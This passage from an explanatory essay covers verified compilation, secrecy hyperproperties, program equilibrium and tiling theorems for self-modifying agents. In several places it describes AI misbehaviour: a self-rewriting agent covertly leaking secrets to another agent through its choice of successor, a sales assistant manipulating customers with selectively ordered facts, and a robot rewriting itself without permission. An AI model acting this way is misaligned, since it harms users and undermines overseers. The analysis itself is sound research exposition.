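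A compiler has the same weakness if it runs as a server for many users. It can translate a program in many correct ways, and the one it chooses for one user might reveal another user's confidential source code. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. Refinement preserves every requirement on single behaviours but can break secrecy.

### Two servers that meet one specification

Suppose the employee has two messages, A and B, and the boss's inbox either contains a plan for layoffs or doesn't. A behaviour then consists of a secret input (plan or no plan) and the order in which the employee sees the messages.

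| Server | Possible behaviours | Can each order occur with either inbox? | Is the order always the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | plan–AB, plan–BA, no plan–AB, no plan–BA | Yes | No |
| Always AB | plan–AB, no plan–AB | Yes | Yes |
| BA if there is a plan | plan–BA, no plan–AB | No | No |

The second and third servers both refine the first, because each only removes behaviours. But the third lets the employee read the boss's secret from the order of the list. It can produce "plan–BA" but not "no plan–BA", so the order BA reveals that there is a plan. A checker that examines one behaviour at a time can't find this fault, because "plan–BA" is acceptable on its own.

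*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced a general concept for such requirements. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable behaviours, and a program P has it if B(P) is a subset. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *sets* of behaviours, and P has it if B(P) is one of them. Besides secrecy, the paper gives the example of a limit on the mean response time over all runs, which is a hyperproperty because whether one slow response is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

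The last two columns of the table show two ways to define secrecy. The first requires every order to be possible whatever the boss's inbox contains. The free-choice server meets this requirement, but refinement may not preserve it. This definition is also weak because it ignores probabilities. A server that shows BA 99% of the time when there is a plan and 1% of the time when there isn't would still meet it, although an employee who guesses from one look would be right 99% of the time.

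The last column shows a stricter requirement called observational determinism, which says that runs with the same public inputs must look the same to the employee. Removing behaviours can't create a pair of runs that look different, so refinement preserves this requirement. Clarkson and Schneider prove that refinement always preserves a hyperproperty if and only if, whenever a set of behaviours has it, all subsets of that set have it too. But the starting program must already satisfy observational determinism, and the free-choice server doesn't, so its makers would have to give up the open choice before the chain of rewrites begins.

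They could instead use a stricter kind of refinement. Morgan (2006) defines ignorance-preserving refinement, under which a new version must leave an observer as ignorant as the old one did. Under the definition in *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement* (Alur, Černý and Zdancewic), an implementation may leak a secret only if its specification also leaks it. Both definitions rule out the third server. Kammüller's *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (2024) applies Morgan's solution in a security framework built on the proof assistant Isabelle.

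Checking such a requirement means comparing runs. For observational determinism, the prover can run two copies of the program side by side, with the same public inputs but different secrets, and show that their public outputs never differ. This turns a hyperproperty of one program into an invariant of a pair. Other requirements may involve more copies, such as five when a system splits a secret into five shares and must never output all of them across its runs.

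### What the model leaves out

Even if the makers fix the order of the list, the server may still take longer to answer when the boss has more mail. If the total time is the same, the server may still write to memory on a different schedule, and a spy who rents space on the same cloud machine might notice. These indirect leaks are called side channels. They can appear even when a rewrite settles no open choice, because the formal model may not include time or memory traffic.

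*Secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures* (Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte, 2018) gives a standard example from encryption. A program raises a number *x* to a secret power by going through the binary digits of the exponent. It squares the running result at each digit, and also multiplies by *x* if the digit is 1. Suppose each operation takes one microsecond. If the exponent is 13, or 1101 in binary, the four steps take 2, 2, 1 and 2 microseconds, and anyone who can time them can work out the exponent. The remedy is to do the extra multiplication at every digit and discard the result when the digit is 0.

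Cryptographers call this discipline constant-time programming. A program's leakage trace lists the branches it takes and the memory addresses it uses. The program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs have the same leakage trace, even if their secrets differ. Despite the name, its runs don't all have to take the same time.

An ordinary compiler can undo this work. Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte found that version 5.0 of the Clang compiler turned a branch-free selection into a branch on the secret. *Provably secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures* (Laporte, 2018) shows how a plausible optimisation could do similar damage. The original function uses arithmetic to shift a secret letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the optimised version looks up the answer in a table of 26 letters. Both always give the same answer, but the optimised version reads a memory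 address that depends on the secret letter.

### Proving that compilation adds no leak

To rule out such damage, compiler developers need a second theorem, which Blazy sets beside the usual one:

if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S is constant-time, then C is constant-time.

CompCert's original proof can't establish that compilation preserves secrecy, because its simulation squares follow only one run of the source program S and one run of the compiled program C. Requiring S and C to have the same leakage trace would be too strict, since most optimisations change which instructions access memory. The 2018 method instead follows two runs of S with different secrets and the two matching runs of C. The proof must show that if the two runs of S leak the same information as each other, the two runs of C do too. The team verified the method in the proof assistant Coq and applied it to several common optimisations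 for a small language.

Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*, extended this work to CompCert. Some of CompCert's passes did not preserve constant time, so they adjusted those passes and proved that the modified compiler preserves it. They reused much of the original correctness proof, which suggests that makers can add a secrecy theorem to an existing verified rewriter without starting again.

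These proofs assumed deterministic languages, and so avoided the email server's problem. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) addresses it. The paper's main example is the address of temporary memory, which the source language lets the compiler choose. A program reveals this address whenever it uses the memory. If the choice were unrestricted, the compiler could pick an address that encodes a password.

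Their solution replaces the compiler's free choice of address with an unspecified function that takes the leakage trace so far and returns the next address. An attacker is assumed to know that trace already. The programmer proves that, whichever function the compiler uses, the program's leakage depends only on that function and on public inputs. The compiler's developers prove that its choices come from such a function.

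The order of the logical statements matters. Let *u* be a public username and *s* a secret passphrase, and compare two requirements:

- There is a function *f* such that, for all *u* and *s*, the leakage is *f*(*u*).
- For every *s* there is a function *f* such that, for all *u*, the leakage is *f*(*u*).

Requiring one *f* to work for all passphrases keeps the passphrase secret, but allowing a different *f* for each passphrase can reveal it, because that *f* could return the passphrase itself.

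Similar mistakes are easy to make. The team considered a simpler definition that compares the leakage with the list of choices made during the run. This definition would approve a program that allocates memory once for each unit of a secret number, because the length of the list already reveals the number. In the team's first attempt, two consecutive allocations always received the same address unless the program leaked something between them.

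The team proved the theorem for an existing compiler without having to change it. The compiler translates a C-like language into machine code for RISC-V processors. The project took about a year, most of it spent looking for the right specification and proof strategy. One of their test programs reads a password and compares it with the correct one. They proved that its compiled code leaks the length of the typed password but not its characters.

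The theorem covers only programs that finish and only leaks that the processor model includes. Real processors also guess which branch a program will take and start work on it early, which can expose secrets even in constant-time code. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small compiler preserves a stricter property that accounts for such guesses. The paper also mentions a report that Clang, an ordinary compiler, can turn code from the verified tool Fiat Cryptography into branching code, which can remove the code's protection.

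### A password that stays in memory

Some optimisations remove a protection because it has no effect that the model records. In *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, D’Silva, Payer and Song describe a function that reads a password, computes a hash (a scrambled version) of it, overwrites the password with zeros and returns the hash. The program never reads the zeros, so a standard optimisation called dead store elimination deletes the instruction that writes them. The function still returns the same hash, but the password stays in memory, where an attacker may find it through a flaw elsewhere in the application.

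Researchers have formally proved this optimisation correct, but D'Silva and colleagues explain that the proofs model the state of the program, not the state of the underlying machine. CompCert's register allocation similarly ignores values that the program will never read again. Another standard optimisation copies the body of a function into the code that calls it. This can keep a password in memory for as long as the calling function runs, even if an auditor approved the copied function.

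Programmers could switch off all optimisations, but the code might then run five times slower. They could instead check for new leaks after each rewrite, but *Securing a Compiler Transformation* (2016) shows that for dead store elimination this is much harder than checking correctness. A correctness check takes polynomial time, so the work stays manageable as programs grow. Deciding whether the optimisation added a leak is undecidable in general, and even for finite-state programs it is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. However, there is an efficient version of dead store elimination that never adds a leak. A self-rewriting agent may therefore do better with a rewriter designed to protect secrets than with a checker that searches for leaks afterwards.

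### When the neighbouring code is hostile

The proofs so far treat a program as complete. But a secure encryption library may run inside a web browser with millions of lines of other code. If an attacker takes over the browser, their code may read the library's memory directly, which no code in the library's source language could do. A warehouse robot faces a similar risk if it loads a route planner from another company.

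Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018), in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, study guarantees that hold whatever the neighbouring code does. Let P be a partial program, P′ its compiled version, and C[P] the result of linking P with other code C. The compiler robustly preserves a specification if

B(C[P]) ⊆ Spec for every source-level C implies B(D[P′]) ⊆ Spec for every machine-level D.

Ordinary semantic preservation doesn't imply robust preservation, because an attacker D linked with the compiled program P′ may do things that no source-level attacker C can do. To prove that a compiler robustly preserves every specification, the prover takes any behaviour of D[P′] and constructs a C that produces the same behaviour with the source program P. Attacks on the compiled program then can't achieve anything that was impossible at source level.

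The more kinds of property a compiler has to preserve in this way, the more protection the program needs.

| What must survive | What the hostile code must be unable to do | What one source-level attacker must reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of single behaviours, such as "never opens the door" | Act outside its permitted limits, or change the program's data | One behaviour |
| Hyperproperties, such as secrecy | Also read the program's data | Several behaviours of one program |
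| Relations between programs, such as "these two behave alike" | Also learn about the program's code | Behaviours of several programs |

A secret number illustrates the difference between the first row and the second. Suppose hostile code reads the number 7 from memory in one run. A source-level attacker can reproduce that behaviour by guessing 7, but the same attacker can't also reproduce a second run in which the number is 8. A compiler can therefore preserve every property of single behaviours and still let neighbouring code read all the program's secrets.

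Hiding a program's code adds still more overhead, because it may require padding all programs to the same size and clearing registers whenever control passes to other code. Hostile code that can measure time may still defeat these protections.

Requiring a compiler to preserve *all* hyperproperties would be too strict for most purposes. "Both orders remain possible" is a hyperproperty, so the compiler could never settle a choice that the source program leaves open. The compiler can refine the program if it only has to preserve hyperproperties that, when true of a set of behaviors, are also true of every subset.

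Before this work, researchers had mostly aimed for full abstraction. Its security requirement is that if no source-level code can tell two programs apart, no machine-level code can tell their compiled versions apart. Full abstraction is hard to achieve, but Abate and colleagues show that it doesn't guarantee even basic safety. In their example, a source function accepts only "true" or "false" and always returns 0. The machine language has only numbers, so the compiler represents "true" as 0 and "false" as 1. When hostile code passes in 3, the compiled function returns 42 instead of 0.

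The compiler adds the same extra behaviour to every function of this type, so the addition doesn't help anyone tell two functions apart. The compiler is fully abstract, and it is also correct for all ordinary inputs. But the compiled function can output 42, which the source function never could. A compiler can therefore keep indistinguishable programs indistinguishable and still let a program do something it must never do.

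### A menu of acceptable functions

Chlipala's menu of safe functions also remedies harmful open choices. The system picks one function from the menu, and since every function on it is deterministic, the system then has no open choices left.

In the email example, a deterministic server chooses one of two orders for each of the two possible states of the boss's inbox. All 2² = 4 such servers meet the original specification, but only "always AB" and "always BA" ignore the boss's inbox, so only these two belong on the menu. A realistic menu might contain every function that sorts messages using only the employee's own mail. It would exclude sorting by position on a shared disk if other people's mail affects that position, so preserving secrecy may make the server somewhat slower.

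The menu works because it lists whole programs. A hyperproperty is already a menu in this sense, since it lists the acceptable sets of behaviours. *Pop-Refinement* (Coglio, 2025) describes a method of program development based on the same idea. It starts with a condition that many programs satisfy and narrows it step by step until only one program is left. That program was one of the original candidates, so it meets any requirement that they all met, including secrecy.

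Someone still has to specify what a program may leak, which can be difficult even for a simple login program. Its leakage must depend partly on the password, because the program has to do different things for right and wrong passwords. Conoly and colleagues therefore let the leakage depend on whether the entered and stored passwords match, but on nothing else about them. For their other password program, they also had to decide that the password's length could become public. A compiler can't make such decisions, because they depend on what the program is for.

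Larger goals make the problem much harder. Chlipala imagines a menu of designs for future factories, where "we may somehow know" that every design respects human rights. Knowing this is the hard part. With a menu, we have to recognise acceptable functions instead of controlling a clever system. This is real progress for sorting email, but nobody has a formal definition of human rights to check the functions against.

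### Can the choice itself carry information?

Choosing only from safe functions doesn't guarantee secrecy if the system reads the secret before it chooses. The email server could pick "always AB" when the boss has no layoff plan and "always BA" when the boss has one. Neither function reveals the secret by itself, but the employee learns it from which one the server uses.

*A probabilistic approach to information hiding* (McIver, 2003) links the refinement paradox to a "mole", an insider who sends secrets out through an agreed code of permitted actions. Any choice the specification leaves open can give the mole a way to signal. A self-rewriting agent could likewise signal to another agent through its choice of successor.

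A single choice among *n* functions can reveal at most log₂ *n* bits, so choosing once from 1,024 functions can leak up to 10 bits. This limit rises with every rewrite. An agent that chooses again at each of a thousand rewrites could leak up to 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of plain text, even though every function it can choose is safe.

The makers can close this channel by requiring the choice to depend only on public information. Chlipala includes this condition when he describes his group's compiler work. An agent that improves by experience may have trouble meeting the condition, because its experience includes secrets that people have entrusted to it. For example, if an email server learns which order works best by studying everyone's mail, its choice depends on that mail. Its makers could train it on public examples, or limit how often it chooses and accept a small leak.

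Which information is public also depends on the case. Under the theorem of Conoly and colleagues, the compiler's choices may depend on the text of the program it compiles. This is fine if the secret is a password that the program will read later. On the shared compile server, the secret is the source code, so the server's operators would need a different theorem, showing that one user's source code does not affect what another user receives.

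### Privacy, equal treatment and manipulation

Several human values, including fairness, have the same form as secrecy. Suppose the warehouse robot must send out every order within two days, but its program doesn't specify which orders go first. A rewrite could send orders from a rich district on the first day and orders from a poor district on the second. Every order leaves on time, so the rewrite is a correct refinement. Detecting the unfairness requires comparing two orders that are identical except for the district.

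Equal treatment in this strict sense is observational determinism, with the district as the secret. If the robot's current program already ignores the district, refinement preserves this. But if the program leaves the sequence unspecified, or allows a random choice that the model treats as unspecified, a rewrite may introduce discrimination.

Fairness on average is easier to break. Suppose the makers require the mean delay over a district's possible runs to be at most one day, and the district has two equally weighted runs, with delays of 0.5 and 1.3 days. The mean is 0.9 days. A refinement that removes the faster run raises the mean to 1.3 days, above the limit, even though the slower run was always allowed.

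Manipulation is harder to define. A sales assistant might have permission to present true facts about a product in any order. After a rewrite, it could choose the order most likely to make each customer buy. Every statement would still be true and every order permitted. To detect the manipulation, someone would have to ask what the assistant would have said to the same customer if it had nothing to gain from a sale.

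The makers could try to require that the assistant's advice not depend on its expected profit, which would make the profit another kind of secret. They would also have to decide which facts about a customer the assistant may use. Choosing simpler words for a child is usually considerate, but choosing more frightening words for an anxious person may be manipulative. Someone has to state that distinction before a proof can enforce it.

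## What if others react to the agent's code?

Other machines and people can often tell which program an agent runs. They may treat the agent differently after a rewrite, even if the rewrite leaves its behaviour unchanged. Game theorists have a simple model of this, in which programs read each other's code before they act.

### Programs that help only their copies

Suppose two robots from different companies share a warehouse, and each can clear blocked aisles for the other. Each robot starts with 1 unit of utility. Helping lowers a robot's own utility by 1 unit and raises the other's by 2, so each robot's total depends on both robots' choices.

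| | Other robot helps | Other robot refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **This robot helps** | 2 | 0 |
| **This robot refuses** | 3 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other robot does, refusing earns 1 unit more than helping. If both robots refuse for this reason, each gets 1, although each would get 2 if both helped.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changed the game so that each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. Both companies could submit this one: "If the other program's text is the same as mine, help; otherwise refuse." The texts match, so each robot gets 2. A company that submits any other program is refused help and gets at most 1. Neither company can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

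Now suppose one company recompiles its robot's program with a verified compiler. The text has changed, so the other robot refuses to help. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that even a changed comment would have this effect. The recompiled robot's choice depends on where it gets its own text. If it looks up its current text, it finds a mismatch and refuses too, so each robot gets 1. If it uses a stored copy of the old text, it finds a match and helps, so it gets 0 and the other robot gets 3. In that second case, the robot responds to every other program exactly as it did before, but it would have done better by refusing.

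Tennenholtz proved that programs of this type can sustain many other bargains. A bargain only has to give each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to hurt it, which is 1 in the example. If one robot always helps and the other helps half the time, they average 1 and 2.5. Programs can sustain this lopsided bargain by punishing any change to a program's text, even one that only makes it faster.

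### Cooperation by proof

A program could carry a list of the source code it accepts, but somebody would have to choose the entries in advance, and an agent that rewrites itself would soon have code that isn't on the list. The program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

Randomness can end this regress. Suppose each program has a 1 in 20 chance of helping outright, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. Two such programs always help each other, after about 20 nested runs on average. A program that always refuses gets 0.05 · 3 + 0.95 · 1 = 1.1 against one of them, which is less than it would get by helping. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) includes programs of this type. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program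 Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer explain that simulation is attractive because it treats two programs the same way if they act the same.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used proofs instead. Their program FairBot helps another program if it can prove, from standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will help it, and otherwise refuses. Two FairBots help each other, even though each might seem to be waiting for the other. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, all of them either expected both proof searches to fail or gave an invalid reason for success.

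In fact both searches succeed, even if different programmers wrote the two FairBots in different languages. Let A be "robot 1 helps robot 2" and B be "robot 2 helps robot 1". As before, □A means that A is provable, and ∧ means "and". Robot 1 helps if it can prove B, and robot 2 helps if it can prove A, so arithmetic proves □B → A and □A → B. The rest takes four steps:

1. Together, these two statements give (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
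2. Anyone who has a proof of A ∧ B can derive A and B separately, so □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
3. Steps 1 and 2 give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves A ∧ B.

Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from trusting its own proofs in general, here lets two agents cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument for AI agents that respond to each other's policies.

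### What a rewritten agent gets back

FairBot solves much of the recompiled robot's problem. Barasz and colleagues call two programs behaviourally equivalent if arithmetic proves that they make the same choice against every opponent. They show that FairBot and a family of similar programs treat equivalent programs alike. A semantic preservation theorem can supply the proof of equivalence if it holds in a logic the other robot accepts.

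The other robot also has to find the proof. Critch replaced FairBot's unlimited search with one that considers only proofs up to a certain length, and showed that two such programs still cooperate if the limits are high enough. If the limit is too low, FairBot refuses to help even a program that always helps. Heavy optimisation could make a robot's code harder to reason about and so reduce the help it gets. The robot could avoid this by sending its preservation proof with the new code, as in proof-carrying code.

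Recompiling can also remove a protection. If arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never helps an opponent that refuses to help it. But suppose FairBot refers to itself through a stored copy of its text, and the compiler leaves that copy unchanged. The compiled program then looks for a proof that the opponent would help the *old* version. Barasz and colleagues call such a program JustBot. An opponent that compares texts and helps only the old version receives JustBot's help without returning it, so JustBot gets 0 and the opponent 3. No program in the FairBot family can exploit JustBot this way. To keep the protection, the compiler would have to update the stored copy, which changes how the program responds to some opponents.

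A change that looks generous can also leave an agent worse off. FairBot gets 2 against a program that always helps, although it could get 3 by refusing. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would refuse to help a program that always refuses. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it would stop helping a FairBot that rewrote itself to help everyone.

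All this depends on which programs the agent meets. For any program, someone can write an opponent that helps every program except that one, so no program does best against all opponents. The model also assumes that the programs exchange their code reliably and have time for very long computations, which Barasz and colleagues acknowledge is artificial.

### The effective policy

If an environment can reward or punish an agent for any detail of its code, it can punish the agent for staying as it is. A theorem showing that an agent will not want to change itself therefore has to exclude such environments. Demski and colleagues do this with an assumption they call Policy Fairness.

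In the model, a self-modifying action, such as a robot editing its own program at 8:00, changes some of the agent's later responses to what it observes. The effective policy is the result of replacing each self-modifying action with one that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, and writing the new responses directly into the policy, until no self-modifying actions are left.

| Observation | Policy with self-modification | Effective policy |
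|---|---|---|
| It is 8:00 | Change the 9:00 response from "go" to "charge" | Make the same outward movements, but change nothing |
| It is 9:00 | Go | Charge |

An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases. Write eff(π) for the effective policy of π, and EU(π) for the utility the agent expects if it follows π. Policy Fairness then says:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then EU(π₁) = EU(π₂).

The theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy before observing anything, picking one that maximizes expected utility. Such an agent follows a version of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Under Policy Fairness, it never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. To prove this, let π be any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy, eff(π), contains no self-modification, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). This gives π and eff(π) the same effective policy, so by Policy Fairness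 the agent expects the same utility from both. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative that leaves the agent's program unchanged.

The agent may still modify itself when two policies tie. The model also assumes that every self-modification works exactly as intended, which a verified compiler is supposed to guarantee for one kind of rewrite. Under Policy Fairness, speed has no value unless response time counts as part of the behaviour, so it leaves out a common reason to rewrite a program.

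### Trust without predicting every choice

Demski and colleagues find this result "not very satisfying". The agent makes only one choice, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. A real agent can't work out its response to every possible observation in advance, so it has to decide some things as it goes.

They therefore turn to an earlier version of Dai's theory, which chooses the response to each observation separately. An agent that follows it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent twice has to choose between pressing a red button and a green one, and the experimenter erases its memory in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability *p*, the expected value of pressing red is 5*p* dollars and that of pressing green is 10(1 − *p*) dollars. When *p* is above 2/3,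 it presses red, although pressing green both times would earn more. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself into one that chooses its whole policy at once.

Demski and colleagues first exclude these cases by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also judges each response in it to be at least as good as its own response. With Policy Fairness, this again implies that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the agent then trusts itself because of what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

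Their third theorem relies more on the agent's reasoning about itself. The agent knows the rule its later self will use to choose, but not what it will choose. The theorem replaces the two earlier assumptions with five more detailed ones, including these:

- **Limited self-modification:** each self-modifying action changes exactly one response and cannot force further self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness:** the agent expects the same utility from changing a later response as from making only the outward movements and giving the new response anyway.
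- **Faith in its best choice:** the agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best available option, even though it doesn't yet know which option that is.

Demski and colleagues call the first restriction severe. They compare the third assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. A player who has to think about a position usually doesn't know this.

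A follow-up manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the third assumption. If the agent underestimates its best later choice by at most ε, a self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most ε, because the error doesn't grow in the proof. For an agent that keeps learning, the manuscript shows that the average error falls to zero under further conditions. The agent can meet these conditions by continuing to try every combination of responses, less and less often. It doesn't have to change itself irreversibly to do this, because it can give the new response directly.

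A robot can make many errors even if its average error falls to zero. If it misjudged a rewrite on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 1,000 errors in a million days, yet its average error would still fall towards zero. If one bad rewrite can ruin the robot, the average matters less than the first serious error. The manuscript also keeps fine-grained fairness and the limit of one response per self-modification, and lists weakening that limit as an open problem.

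In working notes, Demski (abramdemski, 2025) describes trying to improve the theorems by letting different instances of the agent communicate. His first proof sketch was wrong. According to *Abram Demski*, his profile at the research mentoring programme MATS, he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and instead asks when one learning system with limited computing power should trust another. One system represents human scientific progress and the other represents progress in AI.

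### A robot whose signature is on a list

Policy Fairness supplies the step from preserved behaviour to preserved outcomes. A compiler proof can show that a successor responds as its predecessor did, but the successor gets the same results only if its surroundings respond to its behaviour alone. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents needs a similar assumption. It fails in several ordinary ways:

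- **Others read the code.** A trading partner may deal only with programs it has already examined, or an attacker may know a weakness in one particular version.
- **Programs use different amounts of time and energy.** A robot with a more efficient controller may finish its round before its battery runs out.
- **Permissions depend on a signature.** A security system may admit only certain program files, whatever other files would do.

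Suppose the other machines in the warehouse give way to the robot only if its controller's signature, a short code computed from the program file, is on a list. The robot makes 100 deliveries a shift. It recompiles its controller, which then works faster and still gives the same commands in all four situations. The new file has a new signature that isn't on the list, so the robot has to wait at every crossing. It makes 60 deliveries a shift, instead of the 105 it would make if the other machines still gave way. This rewrite would pass checks for same behaviour, refinement and same specification. It would fail a check of expected utility only if the robot's model of the warehouse included the list. Policy Fairness concerns the agent's expectations, so a robot whose model omits the list can satisfy it and still lose 40 deliveries a shift.

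The warehouse's owners could accept any new file that comes with a proof that it is equivalent to a listed one. The other machines, or whoever maintains the list, would then have to trust a proof checker. But the owners may want a person to examine every new controller, and in that case the loss of deliveries is useful because it discourages the robot from rewriting itself without permission. The list can also miss changes in the robot's behavior. If a listed controller reads its commands from a separate file, someone can change everything the robot does by editing that file, without changing the signature.

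A list can also push an agent towards different behaviour. Suppose the owners remove the robot's present controller from the list, which cuts its deliveries to 60 a shift. Another company's controller, which is still listed, would make 90 deliveries a shift but never carries fragile boxes. If the robot's utility function counts only deliveries, the robot strictly prefers to install the other controller. Under Policy Fairness, it could get the same 90 deliveries by imitating that controller while keeping its own program, and it could go back to carrying fragile boxes whenever that became worthwhile. With the list in force, imitation doesn't increase its deliveries, and once it installs the other controller, it will never carry fragile boxes again.

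## Why does the same behaviour not ensure the same values?

If nobody reads the robot's code and its surroundings respond only to what it does, as Policy Fairness requires, there is a strong argument that a successor with the same behaviour loses nothing of value. Suppose the successor gives the same output as its predecessor after every possible history of inputs, and each robot is run in the same warehouse. Both start with the same input, so both give the same first output. The warehouse then responds to both in the same way, so both receive the same second input, and so on. If chance plays a part, the probabilities match instead. Any utility function that depends only on what happens in the warehouse therefore gives both robots the same score.

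The argument is sound even in an open environment because it does not depend on what the environment contains. Anyone who objects that the successor no longer "really" cares about people has to explain how that would affect them.

But the argument only compares the successor with its predecessor. It doesn't show that either robot does what its makers want. It also requires the two to agree on every possible history, and testers see only a few. Finally, it assumes that the set of possible inputs is fixed. Suppose the successor has replaced its utility function with an equivalent table of commands. If the makers then fit a new sensor, a robot with a utility function can work out how to respond to the new readings, but the table has no rows for them.

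### Requirements concern the world

Requirements engineers study the gap between what a machine does and what its owners want from it. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, expresses the connection in a formula:

E, S ⊢ R.

R is the requirement, a condition the customer wants to hold in the world. S is the specification, a condition on what the machine does at its boundary. E is a set of domain assumptions, facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by logic alone.

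Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work through the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. The turnstile's computer can't detect entries or make anyone pay. It can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock the barrier. The designers therefore rely on two facts about the turnstile: each entry needs its own push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. The requirement then follows from

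entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins.

The first inequality is a domain assumption. The specification has to ensure the second by requiring the computer to lock the barrier whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins. The computer has 760 milliseconds to do this, because hydraulic damping delays the next push by at least that long. If the damper wears out, a visitor may get in free even though the program works as before.

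Jackson and Zave compare deriving a specification from a requirement to program refinement. Refining a specification into a program relies on properties of the computer, whereas deriving the specification relies on properties of the environment. Zave later wrote that the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements. A compiler proof covers only the steps from specification to program.

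The warehouse robot's safety has the same structure.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement R | The robot never drives into a person |
| Specification S | The robot stops in time whenever its sensor reports a person |
| Assumption E | The sensor reports every person ahead |

The sensor points straight ahead from a height of 1.2 metres, so it misses anyone shorter. While only adult staff use the warehouse, E is true for anyone standing in an aisle. Then the owners invite a school class, and a child 1.1 metres tall stands in an aisle. The sensor reports a clear way and the robot drives on. The robot still satisfies S, but R is now false. If a thousand proved rewrites have preserved S, the thousandth successor will drive at the child just as the first robot would have, even though no compiler or checker has made an error.

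The owners may have invited the class because of the robot's excellent safety record, in which case the robot helped to make its own assumption false. Jackson points out that a new system usually changes its surroundings, so E has to describe them as they will be once the system is running. People's habits are especially hard to predict.

Words can also hide a false assumption. One cause of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant was an indicator that showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator was responding to the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not to the valve's position. Jackson recommends writing down, for each basic term, a rule for recognising what it refers to in the world. For the robot, "person ahead" would then turn out to mean "something at a height of 1.2 metres blocks the sensor".

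### Writing the assumptions down

Engineers can build domain assumptions into a proof with assume–guarantee contracts. A contract pairs an assumption A with a guarantee G, and a component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A does. One component's guarantee can satisfy another's assumption.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance gate | Staff don't hold it open | Everyone inside is at least 1.2 metres tall |
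| Sensor | Everyone inside is at least 1.2 metres tall | It reports every person ahead |
| Controller | The sensor reports every person ahead | The robot stops for every person ahead |

Together these contracts guarantee that the robot stops for everyone, as long as staff don't hold the gate open. They also force the owners to deal with the school visit at the gate, before a child reaches an aisle.

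A successor with contract (A′, G′) can safely replace a component with contract (A, G) if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

A implies A′, and, whenever A holds, G′ implies G.

A new controller that recognised only people in reflective vests would fail this test, because it assumes something that the old one didn't.

Contracts can depend on each other. Suppose the sensor works only while the robot drives slowly, and the controller guarantees slow driving only while the sensor works. This mutual dependence doesn't show that either guarantee holds. A valid proof uses induction over time to show that both guarantees hold at the start, and that each holds at the next moment if the other has held up to now.

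When an assumption fails, the contract requires nothing, so a successor has the same dangerous freedom as when a precondition isn't met. A monitor can help by stopping the robot when its observations contradict the assumptions. But a monitor that uses only the robot's sensor couldn't detect the child, because every reading is consistent with an empty aisle.

The list of assumptions is also never complete in an open environment. The height rule at the gate doesn't cover an adult who kneels to tie a shoelace or lies injured on the floor. The makers can add these cases, but Jackson warns that any general statement about the physical world may have "an unlimited number of exceptions". Adding a final assumption that nothing else goes wrong would make the proof valid, but nobody could check whether that assumption was true.

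### When the agent's model of the world changes

The school visit made an assumption false, but "never drive into a person" still meant the same thing. But an agent that learns may discover that the terms of its goal don't fit the world at all. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of its surroundings. The paper's example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't treat atoms as basic objects, its utility function no longer assigns a value to any state.

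De Blanc's solution translates the new states into old ones. Let U give the utility of each state in the old model, and let φ assign each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is then the expected value of U under that distribution.

The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc uses a second translation in the other direction and compares the two models' predictions. A new state is translated into old terms, the old model predicts what an action will do, and the result is translated back. This should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should agree as closely as possible about what the agent will see. A program adjusts both translations to make the total disagreement small.

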